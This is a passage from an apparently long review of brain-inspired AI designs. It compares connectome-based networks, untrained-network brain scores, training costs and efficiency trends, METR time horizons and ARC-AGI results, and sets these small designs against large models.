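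Wack (2026) argues that reorganisation of the brain explains differences in intelligence that scaling does not. He proposes four levels of vertebrate intelligence, which he calls rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). Each has its own architecture for producing feedback signals and sending them back through the brain, and its own strategy for supplying the energy this requires. On this view, adding neurons to a primate brain would not by itself produce a human one.

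His most specific evidence concerns ion channels, the pores that let a neuron produce electrical signals. In nine of ten mammal species studied, the density of these channels follows one rule, which fixes how much energy computation uses per unit of cortex. Human neurons are the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts. Wack suggests that this frees energy for white matter, the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. White matter grows faster than the brain as a whole, so long-range communication needs steadily more energy, and he compares this to the energy needed to move data in large AI systems.

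The low channel density is good evidence that the human brain differs from other mammals' in more than size. The rest of the argument is less certain. One unusual species out of ten is not enough to establish what the brain uses the saved energy for, or that this energy produced human intelligence. The proposal also assumes that brains learn from signals resembling backpropagation, which many neuroscientists doubt. Wack's account is compatible with the neuron counts, because the human brain could have the expected number of neurons and still connect them differently.

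### Real wiring compared with shuffled wiring

A *connectome*, a map of the connections in a nervous system, allows a more direct test. Zador and colleagues point out that researchers have mapped the whole fruit fly brain down to individual synapses, while human connectomes come from brain scans and show only the main routes between regions. Researchers can build an artificial network with a connectome's wiring and compare it with a randomly rewired copy that has the same number of connections. If the original does better, its advantage must come from the pattern of connections.

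Many such tests use *reservoir computing*, in which researchers keep the recurrent network's connections fixed and train only a simple output layer that reads its activity. This prevents training from altering the wiring being tested. In a 2021 test published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Laura Suárez and colleagues gave networks based on human brain scans a memory task. The networks with human wiring retained more information about earlier inputs than randomly rewired versions when their activity was tuned to the boundary between dying out and becoming chaotic. However, the same wiring could perform well or poorly depending on that tuning.

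Fabrizio Damicelli, Claus Hilgetag and Alexandros Goulas (2022) built reservoirs from human, macaque and marmoset connectomes and compared them with the random networks that engineers normally use. The brain-based networks did about as well on memory tasks, as long as the researchers allowed enough randomness and variety in the connections. Brain wiring may therefore be better than some scrambled versions of itself but no better than a standard random network, and the second comparison matters more to an engineer.

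Jacob Morra and Mark Daley got a more positive result in 2022 with part of a fruit fly's connectome. When predicting a chaotic series of numbers, their fly-based networks either made smaller errors than ordinary random reservoirs or gave more consistent results from one network to the next. The random networks were not shuffled versions of the fly's wiring, so the difference could come from the general distribution of connections and their strengths rather than the exact circuit.

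The clearest benefits appear when a circuit does the job it evolved for. In 2022 Nikhil Bhattasali, Zador and Tatiana Engel turned the swimming circuit of *C. elegans* into a controller for a simulated swimmer with several joints. The controller worked fairly well before training, learned from much less experience than a standard fully connected network, and had orders of magnitude fewer parameters, though the standard network eventually swam about as well. Tests of the circuit's individual features showed that learning depended on fixing which connections excite and which inhibit, while the connections' starting strengths accounted for the early skill. This resembles the genomic-bottleneck results, in which inherited structure gave a head start but did not raise the final score on images.

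A connectome can also be valuable without improving performance. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system using its real wiring. They set the model's unknown parameters by training it to detect motion in videos. The activity of the model's units then agreed with recordings from real neurons across 26 earlier studies. This is strong evidence that wiring constrains what individual neurons do, but the researchers were testing a theory of the fly's visual system, not proposing a rival to other motion detectors.

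After these controls, the best-supported benefits of real wiring are early skill and fast learning on tasks similar to those the animal performs. The evidence that a connectome makes a better general-purpose network is weak. Ablations of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model also suggest that its looser brain-inspired layout has limited benefit, since repeating the computation mattered more than having two modules.

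### Untrained networks and recorded brain activity

Another kind of experiment tests whether a network's layout makes it resemble a brain before it learns anything. Researchers show the same images or sentences to people and to a network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activities to predict each brain signal. The accuracy of these predictions on new images or sentences is the network's *brain score*. If untrained networks with a particular layout score well, the layout may already share some of the brain's design.

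In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading and listening. Some transformers predicted the recordings reasonably well even before training, when their connections were random, and training raised scores by only about half on average. The researchers suggested that the transformer's layout might share something with the brain's language system.

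Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the three sets of recordings in 2024 and found a simpler explanation for the apparent resemblance between untrained transformers and the brain. Brain signals change slowly, so two scans taken close together tend to be alike. Earlier studies had divided the scans at random between fitting and testing, so neighbouring scans ended up in both groups. With that split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time did better than the language models. In the main set of scans, untrained models explained nothing beyond sentence length and position in the passage.

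Research on vision gives stronger evidence that the layout itself makes a difference. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported in 2025 that convolutional networks with no pretraining could predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people surprisingly well. To do this, each layer had to cover the image in less spatial detail than the last and have many more types of detector. Adding detectors helped other architectures much less, including convolutional networks with key parts removed.

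A network can predict brain activity without seeing well. Even an untrained network that cannot recognise anything by itself can contain features that a fitted formula can use to predict that activity.

### Current positions

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for investment in research that joins the two fields. Their co-authors included Jeff Hawkins, Adam Marblestone and two pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

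*NeuroAI and Beyond*, first released in April 2026 and revised in October, keeps this position after four more years of progress in large models. Zador and colleagues accept that these models now solve open problems in mathematics. They object that nearly all investment goes to transformers trained on fixed datasets, mostly language, although animals navigate, learn and make decisions without language. They expect scaling alone to leave three weaknesses: poor physical skills, little learning after training ends, and heavy use of energy and data. As an example of the first, they write that no existing system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

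Zador and colleagues call these weaknesses architectural, which is the most debatable step in their argument. A robot may also fail because there are far fewer recordings of physical skills than of text, or because its hands have too few sensors. They stress that a human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and they want engineers to design a robot's body and controller together. A better network layout might therefore solve only part of the problem. They also present their programme as a complement to the industry's work, useful whether current methods reach their limits "in three years or in fifteen".

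Researchers also disagree about how much AI has taken from neuroscience so far. Zador and colleagues trace the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, used citations between papers to follow ideas from one field to the other. He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks the way recent AI systems work owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience.

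Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series dispute the size of the gap. One argues that citations can miss influence carried by people who move between the fields. The other stresses that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. Neither point shows that the systems work because of their brain-like features.

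David Sussillo, another co-author of the 2022 paper, has worked as a computational neuroscientist at Stanford and for almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. His interview in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) covers how neuroscience and AI grew apart and where they might meet again. According to the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term. According to the notes to a March podcast, Into the Impossible's *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me* (2026), he argues that larger transformers alone won't produce conscious AI, which is a separate question from whether they will keep becoming more capable.

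## Cost and range of tasks compared with large models

Most existing brain-inspired designs are cheap to train, but they handle only a narrow range of tasks. Ordinary models also need less compute each year to reach a given ability. Both facts make the low training cost a smaller advantage than it seems.

### The designs side by side

The table covers the main designs from the earlier sections.

| Design | Brain feature copied | Size | Tasks tested | Matched comparison | Result without the brain-like part |
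|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecoven and colleagues' network | Neuromodulators that set gain | About 260 units | Three simple games | Yes | Usually slower learning and lower scores |
| Tsuda and colleagues' modulated network | One neuromodulator | 200 units | Up to nine sets of answers to two inputs | Yes, for two sets | A plain network with a cue learned both |
| Costacurta and colleagues' network | Neuromodulators that rescale connections | Up to about 120 units | Angles, timing, recalling a number | Yes | Less reliable on a new angle task |
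| Claret and colleagues' network | Four neuromodulators | About ten hidden units | Logic functions, curves | Partly | Equivalent extra inputs solved all five functions |
| Sandbrink and colleagues' network | Fast gates, slow weights | A few small modules | Simple tasks, relabelled digits | Partly | Relearned each task after every switch |
| NeuraGEM | Fast gates driven by errors | 34 units | Number series, short stories | Partly | Similar with fast units as ordinary inputs |
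| Card-sorting model | Prefrontal control of experts | Several small LSTMs | Card sorting | No | More practice to regain an old rule |
| Miniature Brain Transformer | Five brain regions | 3.7 million parameters | Recall, counting | No | Same accuracy |
| Shallow-brain model | Subcortical shortcut | About 1,000 units | Choosing where to look | No | Not tested |
| Co4 | Neurons with two kinds of input | 8 to 53 million parameters | Text, images, control | On images | Small gap once both networks had four layers |
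| HRM | Slow and fast cortical areas | 27 million parameters | Sudoku, mazes, ARC-AGI | Yes | About 5 points lower on ARC-AGI-1 |
| STRM | Many speeds | Same as TRM | Puzzles, mazes, ARC-AGI | Yes | 9 points lower on Sudoku with one speed |
| HRM-Text | Slow and fast cortical areas | 1 billion parameters | Text | Yes | 7 to 9 points lower on four tests |
| Cognitive map | Map in the hippocampus | 4,608 parameters in the matched test | Navigation, small graphs | Yes | Similar success after three or more times the training |
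| Monty | Cortical columns | About 4 million parameters | 77 household objects | No | One column nearly as accurate as several |
| Genomic bottleneck | Inherited wiring rules | 0.6 to 1.4 million parameters | Digits, photographs, running, a video game | Partly | Shuffled wiring had no skill before training |
| Worm swimming circuit | Wiring of *C. elegans* | Very small | Swimming | No | A standard network eventually swam about as well |

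Apart from the language models descended from HRM, every design here has fewer than 60 million parameters. Few of them were evaluated on the same test, so they cannot be ranked. In matched comparisons, the ordinary network could usually do the same tasks, but scored lower or needed more training. Co4's reported results cover the widest range of tasks, but its text, image and control results come from separately trained networks.

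### How fast ordinary models get cheaper

A saving in training compute loses value over time because researchers keep finding better training methods and data for ordinary models. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a model to match AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year. Hardware also improves, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year.

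Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher rate. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to a model's training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b captures everything else, such as better algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of progress therefore divides the compute needed for a fixed capability by

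e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If ordinary models improve by a factor of g each year, a design that saves a factor of S is worth ln(S) / ln(g) years of ordinary progress.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Tenfold saving | Hundredfold saving | Thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 13.0 years |
| 3 times | Earlier estimate for language models | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
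| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

At a sixfold improvement a year, a design that needs a tenth of the compute is about 15 months ahead. If its developers take longer than that to turn it into a usable system, ordinary models will have caught up. This deadline matters most for designs that cannot use the same improvements. HRM-Text is made of transformer layers, so it could probably benefit from better data and training methods as much as its rivals, in which case its advantage would last. Monty stores points on surfaces and has much less to gain from such improvements.

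The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used. They also assumed the same rate at every scale, although progress may be faster for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs than for those trained with 10²¹, about what HRM-Text used.

HRM-Text's reported 96- to 432-fold saving in compute would equal 2.5 to 3.4 years of progress at the sixfold yearly rate. But Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on a larger model's output, and HRM-Text was partly trained that way. Most of the saving also doesn't depend on the hierarchy. The HRM-Text ablation held compute equal, so measuring the hierarchy's share would require giving the plain transformer more compute until it matched HRM-Text's performance.

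Large developers benefit from the same progress. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter replied that the largest models may still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

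That limit is only five times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs used to train GPT-4. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, five times as much compute adds about 0.27, while GPT-5 scored 1.05 higher than GPT-4. Compute alone therefore explains little of the progress since GPT-4. backslashN worries that this will cause treaties based on monitoring large clusters to fail. Byrnes expects the same problem from brain-like AI.

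Byrnes guessed that the saving would be a thousandfold over the language models of 2022. Ordinary progress, at sixfold a year, has already produced about that saving for models at GPT-4's level. This doesn't confirm his guess, which was about a system with human-level ability.

Large models may also be improving faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic now advance about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change. If efficiency gains also doubled in speed, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and large models would match a tenfold saving in less than eight months.

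### Small ordinary transformers

Small brain-inspired models also compete with small conventional ones. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Both scores fall between those published for HRM and its simplified successor, TRM.

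The comparison is unusually close because Vakde's model, like HRM, trains on the example pairs of the test tasks and learns a separate code for each task. But it writes each grid one token at a time, as a language model does, and has no slow and fast modules. ARC Prize traced HRM's score mainly to its refinement loop, but Vakde's result suggests that a model can reach the same score without revising a whole answer over many passes.

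The nearest equivalents to HRM-Text are open models such as Qwen3.5 2B. Qwen3.5 2B took far more compute to train, but someone who downloads it doesn't pay for that training. HRM-Text is probably more expensive to run because it repeats its layers for every token.

### Twenty watts and fifty gigawatt-hours

The brain's 20 watts is a rate of energy use, whereas the energy used to train a model is a total, measured in kilowatt-hours. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day.

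The energy used to train a model is also shared among all its users. Zador and colleagues give a figure of 50 gigawatt-hours for one leading model. Divided among ten million people, that is 5 kilowatt-hours each, or about what one brain uses in ten days, though each answer takes additional energy. Training HRM-Text took 736 chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts, so the chips used at most about 515 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a brain uses in three years.

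A comparison in operations avoids the problem of units but needs an estimate of what the brain computes. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One common method multiplies three numbers:

FLOPs per second = synapses × signals per second at each synapse × FLOPs per signal

The brain's computation can be estimated by multiplying the number of synapses by the signals each receives per second and the FLOPs needed per signal. The estimate ranges from 10¹³ FLOPs a second, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 signals a second and 1 FLOP per signal, to 10¹⁷, assuming 10¹⁵ synapses, one signal a second and 100 FLOPs per signal. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

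These estimates lead to opposite conclusions about how efficiently people learn. By the age of 32, a person has lived for about a billion seconds. At 10¹³ FLOPs a second, the brain has performed 10²² FLOPs, only ten times the training compute of HRM-Text. At 10¹⁵, the total is 10²⁴, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. At 10¹⁷, it is 10²⁶, the limit that Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models, and the brain would need less data than those models but no less compute.

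Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, doubt that anyone can state the brain's efficiency precisely in FLOPs, because its signals vary continuously and single neurons do some processing in their branches. They cite an initial calculation that imitating the human brain on computers would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That calculation started from a project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, while Carlsmith asked what it would take to perform the same tasks as the human brain. Both could be right, because a computer may not need to reproduce a neuron's chemistry to perform its function.

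### Savings from the chip and savings from the design

Chiel and colleagues explain that neurons in the brain areas for learning and decision-making are mostly inactive and communicate in short bursts. This accounts for part of the brain's energy efficiency. A *spiking network* copies this pattern by having each unit add up its input and send a pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. *Neuromorphic* chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, imitate this behaviour in hardware and can save energy by doing no work for inactive units.

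In 2025, Pan, Feng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced SpikingBrain, a language model that uses spikes. They built it by converting Qwen2.5, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, and training it on about 150 billion more tokens. It performed comparably to ordinary open models. Given an input of 4 million tokens, it produced its first word more than 100 times faster than the ordinary version. About 69% of its internal signals were zero.

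The speedup came mainly from replacing standard attention with forms that need less computation, which engineers had developed for ordinary models and which run on ordinary graphics chips. The zeros, by contrast, come from the spikes. A chip that could skip all of them would do about a third of the arithmetic, and each remaining step might also be simpler. A standard graphics chip gains little because it multiplies most zeros like any other number. The 150 billion tokens were also in addition to the 18 trillion on which Qwen2.5 had already trained.

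How much energy sparse connections save also depends on the chip. Chiel and colleagues point out that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons on dense chips, but only in direct proportion to the number of neurons in the brain. A fully connected network of a million units has 10¹² connections. If each unit received input from only 10,000 others, about as many as a neuron in the cognitive areas, there would be 10¹⁰. This hundredfold reduction comes from the design, but it lowers energy use only if the chip doesn't process the missing connections. To separate the effects of the design and the chip, engineers would have to run both the ordinary and the brain-like network on each kind of chip.

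Brain-inspired designs save the most computation on narrow tasks. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a chip modelled on the cerebellum that ignores routine signals and responds to unexpected ones. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy, twice as fast as conventional systems. According to the headline, it needs 10,000 times fewer calculations. Most heartbeats resemble the one before, so a heart monitor can skip nearly all of its work. A language model can't skip work this way because it has to process each new word.

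### What large models can now do

METR measures a model's range by the length of the tasks it can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give tasks, mostly in software, to models and skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons double about every 3.6 months.

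The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than tests. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

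Models are also weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These weaknesses matter for forecasts, but they hardly narrow the gap between large models and the small designs. Apart from the language models descended from HRM, none of the designs in the table can even process a software task description.

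The ARC-AGI puzzles allow a more direct comparison, because small networks and large models have both been tested on them. The systems below were tested on different versions of the benchmark, and those in the first four rows were built or adapted for ARC puzzles.

| System | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's small transformer | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% | About 0.2 cents a task |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | – |
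| NVARC, 2025 competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | 20 cents a task |
| Fields Model, 2026 competition leader | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Up to about 42 cents a task |
| GPT-6 Astra, notes only | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |

The 42 cents is the $50 budget in ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* divided by 120 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that all the winning systems can run offline. TRM has therefore fallen far behind other specialised systems within about a year, and its low cost no longer makes up for its lower score on these tasks. Small recursive networks can still be useful as components. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the 2025 winner combined parts based on TRM with a larger model that continued to train during the test.

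ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with short games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The cognitive maps from Graz also learn what actions do, but their designers gave them a code for every state and a list of possible actions.

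A higher reasoning setting did not always make Astra more expensive to run. When it carried only its own notes from one move to the next, its cheapest run was at the highest setting. The medium setting scored 38.6% and cost more, at $48,090, because the model took more actions and so needed more calls. When the software also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves, the score at the highest setting rose from 62.7% to 98.6% and the cost fell by a third, without any change to the network.

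### Where a small network wins

A small network has a clear advantage when the same narrow task comes up very often, or when a device has little power and no connection to a data centre. The number of uses at which building one pays off is

n = cost of building it / (large model's cost per use − small network's cost per use)

Suppose a specialised network costs $5,000 to build, mostly in labour and data, and almost nothing to run, while a large model costs one cent per use. The network pays for itself after 500,000 uses. A heart monitor that checks 70 beats a minute would reach that number in five days, while someone who solves one Sudoku a day would need almost 1,400 years.

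Sudoku is also a poor place to look for savings, because an ordinary solver already gets every puzzle right, just as Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route on any known graph. Small learned networks are more useful where no exact method exists, as in recognising an object by touch or controlling a leg. Zador and colleagues consider large models weakest at these physical skills. Monty and the worm circuit are aimed at such problems, although both have worked mainly in simulators.

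Comparisons between these networks and large models pit a system trained for a narrow task against a general one. HRM, for example, beat language models that, unlike it, had not been trained for Sudoku but could do thousands of other things. A company with one task should compare a small brain-inspired network with a small ordinary one trained on the same examples, as Vakde did for ARC-AGI. A company with a thousand different tasks would have to add up the cost of a thousand small networks. It could also have a large model write or train the specialised programs it needs, paying for the large model only once per program.
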